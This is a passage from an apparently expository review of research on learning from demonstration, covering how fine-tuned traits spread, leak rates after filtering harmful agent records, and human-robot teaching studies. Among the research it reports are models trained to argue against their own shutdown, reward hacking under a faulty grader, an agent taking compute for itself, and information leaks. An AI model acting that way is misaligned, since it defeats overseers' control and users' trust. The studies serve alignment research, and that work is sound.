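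A control experiment complicates this account. The researchers replaced the rule with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes. The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers, so about 60% of the gain appeared without any rule. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%.

De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Writing a fixed opening sentence might cue the model to continue in the style of the training examples, including their boxes. But that wouldn't explain why some irrelevant sentences work so much better than others. A comparable control for Anthropic's result would train Claude on refusals padded with irrelevant text.

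Two other experiments came closer to Anthropic's method. One taught a model to give weight to animal suffering, and the other taught it to argue against its own shutdown. In both, a larger model wrote responses and then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit. For comparison, it also wrote versions that kept the recommendation but gave ordinary practical reasons for it. Models trained on the explicit reasons showed more of the trait in new situations. In one conversation, a model playing a university help-desk assistant kept recommending that the university leave it running, although the user had repeatedly asked for just a short incident note.

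These results only weakly support Anthropic's explanation. The animal-welfare score measures how much concern for animals a response expresses, and the comparison responses had lost many of those expressions, so the test partly measures whether the model repeats the kind of remark it saw in training. The comparison responses about shutdown still gave reasons for keeping the model. The shutdown experiment also suggests that explicit reasons can strengthen an unwanted trait as easily as a wanted one.

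De la Fuente and Conmy also found drawbacks to using demonstrations from another model. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 produced stronger traits than rewrites by the small model itself, but they lowered its score more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. In an experiment with a larger model, mixing in that model's own answers to unrelated questions prevented most of the drop. Later fine-tuning on harmless data could also erase the behaviour the demonstrations had taught, while leaving the model's abilities intact. A developer who checks a model only just after training could therefore miss this loss of behaviour.

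### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

Anthropic wanted its lesson to generalize, but *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports a case of unwanted generalization. Language models fine-tuned on code with security flaws misbehaved on a broad range of prompts unrelated to code. Researchers now call the general effect "emergent misalignment".

Like the bookkeeper's five invoices, the demonstrations fit more than one rule, here both "write insecure code" and "harm the user". *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning learns the general rule more efficiently and that the result is more stable. If so, the general rule has an advantage even when the narrow one fits the demonstrations equally well.

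The effect of demonstrations also depends on what they suggest about the person giving them. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared two sets of bad answers. One contained incorrect advice. They produced the other by telling a model to answer as an evil character, leaving the users' questions unchanged. Two public models trained on the evil answers showed clear malicious intent on unrelated questions, while the same models trained on incorrect advice showed almost none. Training on the evil answers barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered them, so the spread of malice wasn't a side effect of the models becoming less capable.

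Their measure counts a response only if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes something illegal or clearly unethical. It doesn't count advice that is merely wrong, so a model that scores zero could still harm a user. Unsafe advice also spreads in experiments that count it.

### Predicting and confining the spread

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in how far bad behaviour spreads. They trained five public models on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. By varying the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, they produced many models with different rates of bad behaviour.

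For any pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate of bad answers on the training subject and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the rate on the new subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, then as the rate on the training subject rises from 50% to 84% to 98%, the rate on the new subject rises from 16% to 34% to 58%. If $\beta$ were 0.3 instead, the rate on the new subject would reach only 34%.

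A line fitted to some models also predicted the results for a model left out of the fit. The median share of variation explained was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. But someone must first measure several models on both subjects to find the line, so developers can't use this method to predict problems in a subject that nobody thought to test.

The usual ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour. Updating only the last three layers of a network lowered the slope more. After training on medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. Mukherjee and colleagues found lower slopes for the last layers in all ten pairs of subjects they tested for unsafe advice, but sycophancy spread about equally to every subject whichever layers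 they trained. They don't know why depth matters for unsafe advice but not for sycophancy.

A model can also learn a behaviour under one set of instructions and show it under another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this with system prompts, the fixed text that a developer puts before the user's message. They trained two public models on each of four behaviours under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. One behaviour was mentioning goblins. OpenAI had found that creature metaphors, rewarded under a "nerdy" persona, also appeared in conversations where they didn't belong.

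They hypothesise that a model has a default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training under a prompt that leaves the model close to its default should change this persona, so the trained behaviour should spread to other prompts. Training under a more unusual prompt should have a more local effect. Before training, they compared the model's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default. The behaviour spread less from prompts where the two differed more, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models.

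A correlation could have other causes, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened. They used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under an unusual prompt as it would by default. When they taught it a new behaviour under that prompt, the behaviour spread more widely in all nine cases. This is fairly good evidence for the hypothesis, though only for fixed system prompts on small models. A persona that builds up gradually over a conversation might work differently.

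The hypothesis also suggests a way to confine a behaviour: train it under one prompt and penalise any change under the default. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right],$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $x$ is a user's message, $s_0$ is the default prompt, $f_0$ is the original model and $f_\theta$ is the model in training. The added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' responses under the default prompt.

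In one test, Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it mentioned them in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With the penalty, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%. The results were similar when they taught it reward hacking, which in this test meant writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The penalty reduced the rate of reward hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%. For the second model, the rate fell from 87.1% to 24.5%, which is still high.

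The penalty applies to good and bad behaviour alike. If Anthropic had added it to its advice training, it would presumably have kept the good behaviour from spreading, so a developer has to decide in advance which behaviours should stay confined to the situations used in training.

### Traits that survive filtering

The simplest way to prevent bad habits would be to remove bad actions from the demonstrations. Dixit tested this with about 1,000 synthetic records of an AI agent using software tools. Some records included harmful steps. In one, an agent analysing students' work slowed down an unrelated program to free up computing power for itself. Dixit had a model remove only the harmful steps, then fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a public model, on the original and edited records.

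The main test was one of Anthropic's fictional company scenarios, in which the agent can leak confidential information. None of the training records resembled it. Each rate comes from 1,000 runs.

| Training records | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| A public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
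| Written by Gemini with harmful steps, which Dixit then removed | 24.6% |
| Written by Gemini with harmful steps left in | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made practically no difference. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent in the original instructions had affected the whole record, perhaps through the choice and order of the remaining steps. Cloud and colleagues, whom Dixit cites, found a similar effect. One model passed a trait to another through data with no apparent connection to it, as long as both started from the same base model. In Dixit's study, the model that wrote the records and the model that learned from them came from different companies.

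The evidence for hidden intent is weaker than the table may suggest. Fine-tuning on Gemini's harmless records also produced about half of the increase, so such fine-tuning does some harm by itself. Cutting steps out of a record may also leave gaps that make the agent's behaviour odd. A control that removed random steps from the harmless records would test whether gaps alone raise the rate of leaks. The test also used only one prompt, run 1,000 times, so the result may not hold for other prompts. All the models scored zero on separate tests of scheming.

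Still, demonstrations may be unsafe even if every visible action in them is harmless, because how someone produced them also matters. A buyer of training data may not be able to find that out.

### How demonstrations can teach a model to invent

A demonstration with a correct answer can still teach a model a bad habit if the model hasn't already learned the facts behind the answer. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a chat in which a user asks about a new company policy and the assistant states it correctly. Training makes that answer more probable. The model can achieve this by storing the policy, but it can also become more likely to state specific details about subjects it hasn't learned, in which case it invents an answer to the next unfamiliar question.

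Kutasov and colleagues taught Claude about its constitution by training models either on documents about it or on chats in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the same content. For every kind of document, models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less than models trained on the chat version. The gap was much smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suspect that a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents and learns how to use it from chats, so a chat full of unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

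They admit that they don't fully understand the result. A simpler explanation may be that chats teach facts less effectively, and a model that has learned fewer facts will get more answers wrong. Someone could separate the two explanations by asking the models about unrelated subjects they know nothing about. If chat training taught a general habit of inventing answers, it should appear there too.

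A similar problem arises when the bookkeeper chooses a cost code because of a phone call. The screen shows her agent the code but nothing to support it, so the agent could learn to enter a plausible code even when it has no evidence. She would struggle to notice this, because an invented code looks the same as a well-founded one.

### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, may spread differently from behaviour copied from demonstrations. A fair comparison would start from one model, use the same prompts and the same standard of good behaviour, and change only the training method. Kutasov and colleagues mention that they used the same prompts for reinforcement learning with similar effects, but they don't give figures for such a comparison.

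Anthropic combined the methods by giving the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first trained on documents about the constitution. The advantage from the documents persisted. This seems to conflict with de la Fuente and Conmy's finding that later training can erase a behaviour, but their later training used harmless examples unrelated to the behaviour they had taught, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour.

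Good behaviour learned through reinforcement learning can also carry over to tasks outside the training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an experiment at OpenAI that replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution. A second model got the same amount of training on the usual data alone. On 53 tests that weren't part of this training, the model with the added conversations scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average and did better on 44. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

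In a stricter version of the experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code, which makes it unlikely that the gains came only from training on similar subjects. But both models in each comparison were trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether training on demonstrations of the same traits would have improved behaviour as broadly.

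Zhao and colleagues tested their penalty while training Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems. The grader was faulty and accepted any solution that came with its own meaningless test. Without the penalty, the model cheated in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% of responses under every prompt and kept most of the improvement in real accuracy.

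When the model had learned cheating from demonstrations, the same kind of penalty only confined the cheating to the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the cheat directly, whereas reinforcement can only reward a cheat the model happens to try, which the penalty makes less likely. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks and slightly different penalties.

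### Demonstrations given at run time

A demonstration given at run time leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it can't cause the lasting changes just described. The agent still has to decide how closely to follow the demonstration. *UI-Mate*, by a team at Tencent, describes an agent whose training addresses this.

Before each action, the agent sees which of the recording's subtasks are done, current or still to come, along with the recorded steps for the current one. In one case, a recording of 323 actions for building part of a simple game became seven subtasks. The agent compares the recorded steps with the live screen and can follow them, skip unnecessary ones or make a new plan. If the recording doesn't match the screen, the agent goes by the screen.

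An agent trained only on matching recordings could learn to copy the next recorded step without looking at the screen. The team tried to prevent this by including some training examples with recordings that partly disagreed with the screen or had nothing to do with it. They also left out minor steps, such as closing pop-up windows, so that the agent had to work those out from the screen.

They then tested the agent with and without a recording of the exact task it had to do. The first two rows below give the average task score. The office tasks have two measures because an agent can complete most of a long task and still fail it.

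| Tasks | Without a recording | With a recording |
|---|---|---|
| 10 long tasks, mostly in game development | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| 30 general desktop tasks | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| 33 office tasks, average progress | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| 33 office tasks, completed in full | 17.2% | 35.4% |

These gains are substantial, since everything else stayed the same within each comparison. But the 30 desktop tasks were ones that the agent had failed without help and a stronger agent could solve, so recordings had more room to help than they would on randomly selected tasks. On one game-development task, the average score over five runs fell slightly with a recording, from 70.0% to 68.6%. And even with a recording of the same task, the agent failed to complete almost two thirds of the office tasks.

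The recordings for the 33 office tasks all came from a stronger AI agent that had already completed the same task. Such an agent probably demonstrates tasks in a more orderly way than most people do, so recordings from ordinary users may be less useful. Studies of people teaching these systems would have to test this.

The harder test is a related task with different names, values or starting conditions. The team has collected 45 human recordings for this, each paired with a similar office task, but it has tried only ten of the pairs in a pilot and leaves a systematic evaluation to future work. The completed tests therefore resemble running the bookkeeper's agent again on the same five stationery invoices, with her recording available to it, and give little indication of what it would do with the roofing invoice.

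## Studies of people who teach a system and then use it

Recordings for a product such as Codex come from whoever is using it, whereas those in UI-Mate's office tests were made by AI. The user chooses what to show, judges whether the system has learned it, and decides whether to let it work alone. Most experiments on how people do this use robots, because researchers can then test how much of the task each person managed to teach.

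### What people choose to demonstrate

Research on learning from demonstration usually grades the learner. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, grade the teacher. Let $B$ be the set of cases the robot should handle, $R$ the set it does handle, and $m$ the number of demonstrations. Their two measures are efficacy, $E$, and efficiency, $\eta$:

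$$E = \frac{|R \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \eta = \frac{E}{m}.$$

A robot that succeeds in 91% of cases after 12 demonstrations has the same efficiency, 7.6%, as one that succeeds in 38% of cases after five. Neither measure includes anything the robot does outside $B$. Sena and Howard chose this deliberately, because a robot that learns to pick plants from a tray does no harm if it can also pick plants just beyond the edge. But for the bookkeeper's agent, this choice leaves out the roofing invoice, as the error bounds do.

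These studies attribute most poor teaching to mistaken beliefs about what the robot has learned. Teachers who overestimate its progress stop too early, and those who underestimate it keep giving demonstrations that add almost nothing. People also make simple mistakes, such as guiding the robot's arm to the wrong object.

In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small arm by hand through a maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points. Each person first taught without feedback. In another phase, a screen showed the path the robot would take from each point after every demonstration, in green if it succeeded and red if it failed. Median efficiency was 7.6% without this visual feedback and 13.4% with it. (The paper reports this as a 180% improvement, but the second figure is 1.8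 times the first.) Adding rules about where to demonstrate next gave 14%, which wasn't significantly better than visual feedback alone.

Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations. Only seven of the 30 did reasonably well, but everyone who saw the pictures got close to full coverage. Sena and Howard don't mention varying the order of the phases, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

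A person can also show the right cases and still convey the wrong requirement. In *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration*, Gustavsson, Iovino and colleagues (2021) asked 14 employees of ABB's research division, none of whom knew the learning method, to teach a robot to stack three cubes and put a fourth in a box. The participants moved the robot's arm by hand and labelled each action "pick", "place" or "drop". From three demonstrations, the software built a behaviour tree, a readable program that chooses actions by checking conditions.

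The robot counts a "place" action as successful only if the object is within 5 cm of the target, but allows 10 cm for a "drop". Three people used "drop" to stack the cubes, which made the tolerance too loose. The robot could accept cubes lying close together as a finished tower, and might not rebuild the tower if it fell. One person used "place" for the cube in the box, which made the tolerance too tight because a cube can roll or bounce once it is inside.

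Relabelling the actions fixed all four programs, so the movements must have been adequate. Seven other people chose the labels well. For another person, the software wrongly inferred that the tower's position depended on the cube meant for the box, and the robot caused a collision when it tried to move the tower. Gustavsson and colleagues excluded the remaining two people, who they say had misunderstood the task and tried to trick the system. A product can't exclude such users, so the success rate in practice might well be lower.

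The loose tolerance is particularly hard for a teacher to notice. If the cubes start far apart, the robot builds the tower correctly. The fault appears only when the cubes start close together or someone knocks the tower over, so a teacher who repeats the original demonstration may never see it.

Another approach is to let the robot choose the demonstrations. Hou and Eiben (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, tested whether its requests also change what people show it afterwards. Their 26 participants used a joystick to make a simulated arm push a cube past an obstacle:

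1. Each participant chose ten starting positions and gave a successful demonstration from each.
2. The robot chose the next ten. For one group, it started close to the goal and moved gradually further away. For the other, it used a method called EARLY, which asks for demonstrations where the robot is most uncertain.
3. The participants chose ten positions again.
4. They did the same for a new task with a second obstacle.

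Eight of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group recognised that the robot was learning in steps, and seven said they then chose positions in order of difficulty themselves. Only one of the 13 in the EARLY group worked out that the robot was asking about areas where it lacked confidence. Five said they changed their strategy, often without understanding why the robot needed help in those areas.

After guidance, the robot's median success rate was 90% with the easy-to-hard method and 0% with EARLY. On the new task, the medians were 45% and 0%. Hou and Eiben trained each group's robot with that group's own method, so these large differences reflect the learning method as well as the teaching. In a separate test with an expert's demonstrations, EARLY reached only about 40% on the first task.

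The change within each group is a fairer measure. The median gain from before guidance to after it was 15 percentage points for the easy-to-hard group and zero for EARLY. This comparison is still flawed, because if a method learns little from anybody, its results can't be used to tell whether its teachers have improved. Training the same method on both groups' demonstrations would have separated the effect of better teaching from the effect of the learning method. The participants' descriptions are probably better evidence that people change what they show when they can make sense of a robot's requests.

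### Whether teachers know what a system has learned

Sena and Howard's maze is small enough to show every path in one picture. Most tasks are too large for that, so a teacher can only watch the robot try a few cases. Sena and Howard's second experiment compared ways of choosing those cases. They recruited 36 workers at a horticultural site, in four groups of nine, to teach a robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100 and put them in a bin. Each worker taught the task from the beginning three times, in sessions of up to 15 minutes.

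| What the teacher could watch | Mean efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Plants the robot hadn't learned to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the session ended | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the latest demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| The robot trying plants that the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| The robot trying the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

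Only the fixed test points produced a significant improvement in efficiency. Watching the robot repeat a demonstration hardly helped, and letting teachers choose the tests didn't help much either, although these workers knew the job well. Sena and Howard conclude that feedback has to show how well the robot generalises, and that novices can't be expected to test this without training.

The last column complicates that conclusion. Each group had 27 sessions with 100 plants, so if the counts cover all the sessions, robots in the group with fixed test points failed to learn about 31% of the plants, compared with 18% to 23% in the other groups. The fixed tests led people to give fewer, more useful demonstrations, which raises efficiency. But a grower who relies on the robot would presumably care more about the plants it can't pick.

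Time may be part of the reason. One attempt by the robot takes about 25 seconds, so each round of five tests after a demonstration takes about two minutes of a 15-minute session. Sena and Howard also suggest that people may have stopped because they thought the robot had seen enough. Giving people more time would help separate these explanations.

Replaying demonstrations did help people catch mistakes. Nobody in the group that replayed them left in a demonstration for the wrong plant, whereas each of the other groups made three or four such errors. Watching her own recording would help the bookkeeper catch similar mistakes.

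Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, automated the choice of what to show teachers. Their 26 participants taught a simulated robot to cross a grid to one of two goals. The robot learned by inverse reinforcement learning and then planned its own routes. After every five demonstrations, half the participants watched five of these routes, chosen by software to roughly match the robot's overall proportion of successes and failures. The other half saw only a percentage score for the robot's performance.

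Both groups predicted what the robot would do from random squares. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of five.

| Prediction | Score only | Score and sample routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first demonstrations | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Next move, at the end | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Final destination, after the first demonstrations | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Final destination, at the end | 3.9 | 4.8 |

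The early predictions are clearer evidence, because the sample routes couldn't yet have improved anyone's teaching. By the end, everyone who had watched the routes had a robot that reached a goal from every square, and such a robot is easier to predict. Gu and colleagues also lost six participants' destination predictions to a data processing error.

Watching the routes made people more accurate but not more confident overall, and they didn't report understanding the robot any better. Gu and colleagues point out that each person experienced only one version, so had nothing to compare it with. Still, a designer who only asked people whether they understood what the robot had learned would have missed the improvement in accuracy.

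The performance score measured success on an easier task than the one participants were asked to teach. They were told to lead the robot to a preferred goal if it was close enough, and otherwise to the less preferred one. But the software counted a route as successful if it ended at any goal the person had demonstrated. A robot could therefore score 100% while going to the wrong goal from some squares, and a person who relied on the score could miss the error.

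A system can display what it plans to do as it works, instead of showing sample runs. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* with 12 people who taught a robot arm to assemble a small chair. The robot started with incomplete information about the task, and participants corrected it by pushing the arm. Each person tried three versions, in varying order. In one, they could only watch the arm. In another, a monitor showed the points the robot planned to reach, in green if it was confident and red if it wasn't. The third version showed the points through an augmented-reality headset, and a wristband squeezed the wearer's wrist when the robot was uncertain.

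When participants had only the arm's movements to go on, they misjudged which chair leg it was aiming for in 35% of trials, and then taught it about the wrong leg. They never made this mistake with either display, unsurprisingly, since the display showed where the robot was going. Perhaps more importantly, the robot also learned to position the parts more accurately with the displays, and most accurately with the headset.

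Participants reported significantly more trust with the monitor than without a display. Average trust was also higher with the headset, but not significantly. Habibian and colleagues take the results as evidence that communicating what a robot has learned increases trust. The robots with displays had also learned the task better, so some extra trust was justified. Appropriate reliance requires people to trust the robot more on the parts it has learned and less on the rest, and the questionnaire can't show whether they did.

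The colours could also mislead. To estimate confidence, the software trained several copies of the policy on the same data from different random starting points and checked whether they agreed, but the copies could all agree and still be wrong. If the bookkeeper's agent worked this way, every copy would have seen only stationery invoices. They might all approve the roof invoice, and the display would then show green for the case she needed to check.

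Habibian and colleagues also describe displays of "critical states", the situations that most affect how well the task goes, although their chair experiment didn't test one. Such displays could be useful for rare but expensive cases. If one invoice in a thousand needs the director's signature, a random sample of five will almost certainly miss it. But software needs information about what makes a case critical to pick it out, and the stationery recordings contain no evidence that the amount matters.

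### Correcting competent and incompetent robots

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people watched a good robot more closely than a bad one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each of the 60 participants supervised a robot arm in 64 trials as it put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm whenever they thought it was going wrong. If left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the others.

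| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

People over-relied more on the incompetent robot and under-relied more on the competent one. They also stepped in slightly sooner with the competent robot, at least when its movements were direct or clearly signalled its target. Wang and colleagues suggest that a good record creates high expectations, so people react to any sign of a mistake, whereas they let a poor robot continue until it is plainly about to fail. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

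Effort is another possible explanation. The incompetent robot needed 48 corrections and the competent one 16, and each correction meant pushing the robot's arm. If people had grown tired, they should have missed more failures later on, but they missed more in the first half. The unnecessary corrections are less certain evidence because they varied widely between people, with an average of 9.8 percentage points and a standard deviation of 17. A few very cautious participants may account for much of the difference.

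Wang and colleagues also advise developers to be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is competent. They report that 7.1% of the competent robot's uncorrected trials were failures, compared with 4.1% for the incompetent one. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. With the incompetent robot, people missed 11.3% of 48 failures, or about five, and left about 16 successes uncorrected, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected trials should have been failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent robot. On these figures, silence is much weaker evidence of success when the robot is incompetent.

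They also suggest that designers consider making a competent robot commit occasional harmless mistakes, so that people make fewer unnecessary corrections. This could backfire if people also started to miss real failures, which may be much worse than losing a few seconds to an unnecessary push.

The experiment also involved no real teaching. Wang and colleagues told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone got the maximum payment. Because the participants had not trained the robot, they had no reason to feel responsible for its initial ability. Someone who has spent an hour teaching a robot might be more forgiving of its mistakes, or more alert to them because they know what they didn't teach it.

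### Why people stop teaching or using such systems

In *Why Programming-by-Demonstration Systems Fail* (2009), the computer scientist Tessa Lau observed that no programming-by-demonstration technology had been widely adopted, despite many publications, and named usability as a critical barrier. She drew lessons from three systems she had worked on: SMARTedit, which learned repetitive text edits from examples; Sheepdog, which learned technical-support procedures from recordings of experts; and CoScripter, which recorded what a user did in a web browser as a script that people could read and edit. Lau advised designers to detect failures and handle them gracefully, make corrections easy and present a model that users can understand. She also recommended allowing partial automation and considering whether people would think the automation worth having.

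These lessons come from someone who built the systems, not from a controlled comparison, so we can't tell from them how many people gave up for each reason. But several are consistent with the results of the later robot experiments.

The clearest case of people giving up is in Gu and colleagues' study. Six participants who saw only the performance score stopped after the tenth round of demonstrations, and four of them had not reached 100%. One said they "gave up" because they "saw no change" in the score. Participants who watched the robot's routes carried on even when its performance dropped. People could tell from the score that something was wrong, but not what to demonstrate next. Those who watched the routes could see that the robot had trouble when it started from one side.

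Wang and colleagues cite work by Hedlund and colleagues in which an incompetent robot lowered people's trust both in the robot and in their own teaching. Users who lose faith in their teaching might stop even though a few well-chosen demonstrations would fix the problem. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Paepcke and colleagues, who found that people with low expectations of a robot were less disappointed by it. A product that promises to learn any task from one recording may therefore make its users more likely to be disappointed and abandon it.

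People sometimes stop using a system because it takes more effort than it saves. In Gustavsson and colleagues' system, a user who has taught the robot to put one cube in a box and now wants it to add a second has to demonstrate the whole task again, three times. The researchers call repeated demonstration tedious and leave the problem to future work. Suppose the bookkeeper spends 30 minutes recording and testing a workflow. The agent then saves her two minutes per invoice, but she spends a minute and a half checking each one, so she needs 60 invoices to recover the 30 minutes. If she expects only 40, dropping the agent is sensible even if it never makes a mistake.

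That calculation improves if she can check faster or fix errors without recording again, which is one argument for showing users an editable procedure. Participants in Gustavsson and colleagues' study could repair a faulty program by changing a label, because the robot had a short list of named actions with known tolerances. The written skills that Codex and Claude produce offer something similar, but a language model has to interpret a skill, whereas the robot runs the behaviour tree directly. The bookkeeper can read the skill to see what instructions the agent has, but she needs the accounts or a reliable record of its actions to find out whether it followed them.

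### Do teachers check only familiar cases?

If success on familiar cases can lead people to over-rely on a system, and a later failure can lead them to abandon it, then it matters which cases they check. These experiments suggest the hypothesis that people tend to check a system on cases like those they demonstrated, because those cases come to mind and are often the only ones at hand. A trained system is also most reliable on those cases, so the checks would make it seem more reliable than it is.

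Suppose an agent handles 95% of familiar cases correctly and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and 30% of the cases it meets in use are unfamiliar. It will be right 78.5% of the time in use. A teacher who tests ten familiar cases has a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes, but with ten cases drawn from actual use, the chance is only 9%. A teacher can test familiar cases honestly and carefully and still not learn how often the agent will be right in use.

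This is an inference that none of these experiments tested directly. The nearest evidence is Sena and Howard's plant experiment, where teachers who could choose which plants to test were not significantly more efficient than those who saw nothing until the end. Choosing uninformative plants could explain this, but the paper doesn't report which plants they chose. These teachers' robots also left the fewest plants unlearned of any group, so their low efficiency may have come from giving more demonstrations than they needed, which would be the opposite of overconfidence.

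Gu and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis a little better. A sample that included failures improved people's predictions from the first round, and one participant said the first routes "kind of caught me off guard". This suggests that people's initial understanding of the robot was wrong in ways they hadn't noticed. It doesn't show that they would have chosen familiar cases to check, because the software chose the cases.

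The designs also make it hard to connect teaching with later reliance. The table counts the people whose data the researchers analysed.

| Study | People | Did they teach the robot? | Did they decide when to overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sena and Howard, maze | 30 | Yes | No |
| Sena and Howard, plants | 36 | Yes | No |
| Gustavsson and colleagues | 12 | Yes | No, though some changed its program |
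| Hou and Eiben | 26 | Yes | No |
| Gu and colleagues | 26 | Yes | No, but they predicted its behaviour |
| Habibian and colleagues | 12 | Yes, by correcting it | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | No, though they believed so | Yes |

Only the chair experiment combined real teaching with decisions about when to step in, and it had 12 participants. Small groups are a particular problem for findings of no difference. With nine people in each of two groups, a difference must be about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large, for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Letting teachers choose their own tests might therefore have a benefit that Sena and Howard's study was too small to detect.

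The participants weren't always typical users either. Most of those in Gu and colleagues' study rated their robotics experience at or above the middle of the scale, and ten of Hou and Eiben's 26 participants had extensive experience of machine learning. People who know how these systems fail may choose better demonstrations and checks.

The other limitation is that the studies were short. Gu and colleagues' sessions lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and the horticultural workers taught for at most 45 minutes in total. No participant had to keep using the system they had taught. A person may check the first 20 invoices carefully, the next 100 less so and the rest not at all, and a short experiment can't record that decline. It also can't distinguish someone who gives up for the afternoon from someone who never opens the program again.

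To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would have people teach a system and choose their own checks before deciding how much work to hand over. The researchers would measure how closely those checks resembled the demonstrations and compare the checks with a random sample of the work. They would then follow the participants for several weeks, including after the system's first serious mistake. The hypothesis would be supported if people who had checked mainly familiar cases handed over more work and were also more likely to stop using the system after that mistake.

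## Experiments on when people accept or reject AI output

Researchers who study reliance usually plant errors in the AI's output or use questions with known answers. A participant sees a case and the AI's answer, then accepts that answer or gives a different one.

### How to measure reliance

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent sorts 100 invoices into those it can approve and those the director has to see, and gets 80 right. The bookkeeper accepts 76 of the 80 right decisions and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Her over-reliance is the share of wrong decisions that she accepts, 14/20 or 70%. Her under-reliance is the share of right decisions that she rejects, 4/80 or 5%.

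With only two options, rejecting a wrong decision always corrects it and rejecting a right one always introduces an error. If the agent is right with probability $p$, and her over-reliance and under-reliance are $O$ and $U$, her final accuracy is

$$A = p(1-U) + (1-p)(1-O) = 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 82\%.$$

A user who accepts 70% of the agent's mistakes can still do slightly better than the agent alone. A more suspicious user might accept 60 of the right decisions and only two of the wrong ones. This lowers over-reliance to 10%, but raises under-reliance to 25% and reduces accuracy to 78%. Because this agent is right four times as often as it is wrong, each percentage point of under-reliance lowers accuracy four times as much as a point of over-reliance. But every mistake has the same effect on accuracy, however much money it loses. If the roofing invoice is among the 14 that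 the bookkeeper wrongly accepts, the suspicious user may well lose less money.

Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review judge reliance in roughly this way. Another ten use a method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which also takes account of what the person would have answered without the AI. Suppose the bookkeeper makes her own decision on each invoice before she sees the agent's:

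| Her first decision | Agent right (80) | Agent wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
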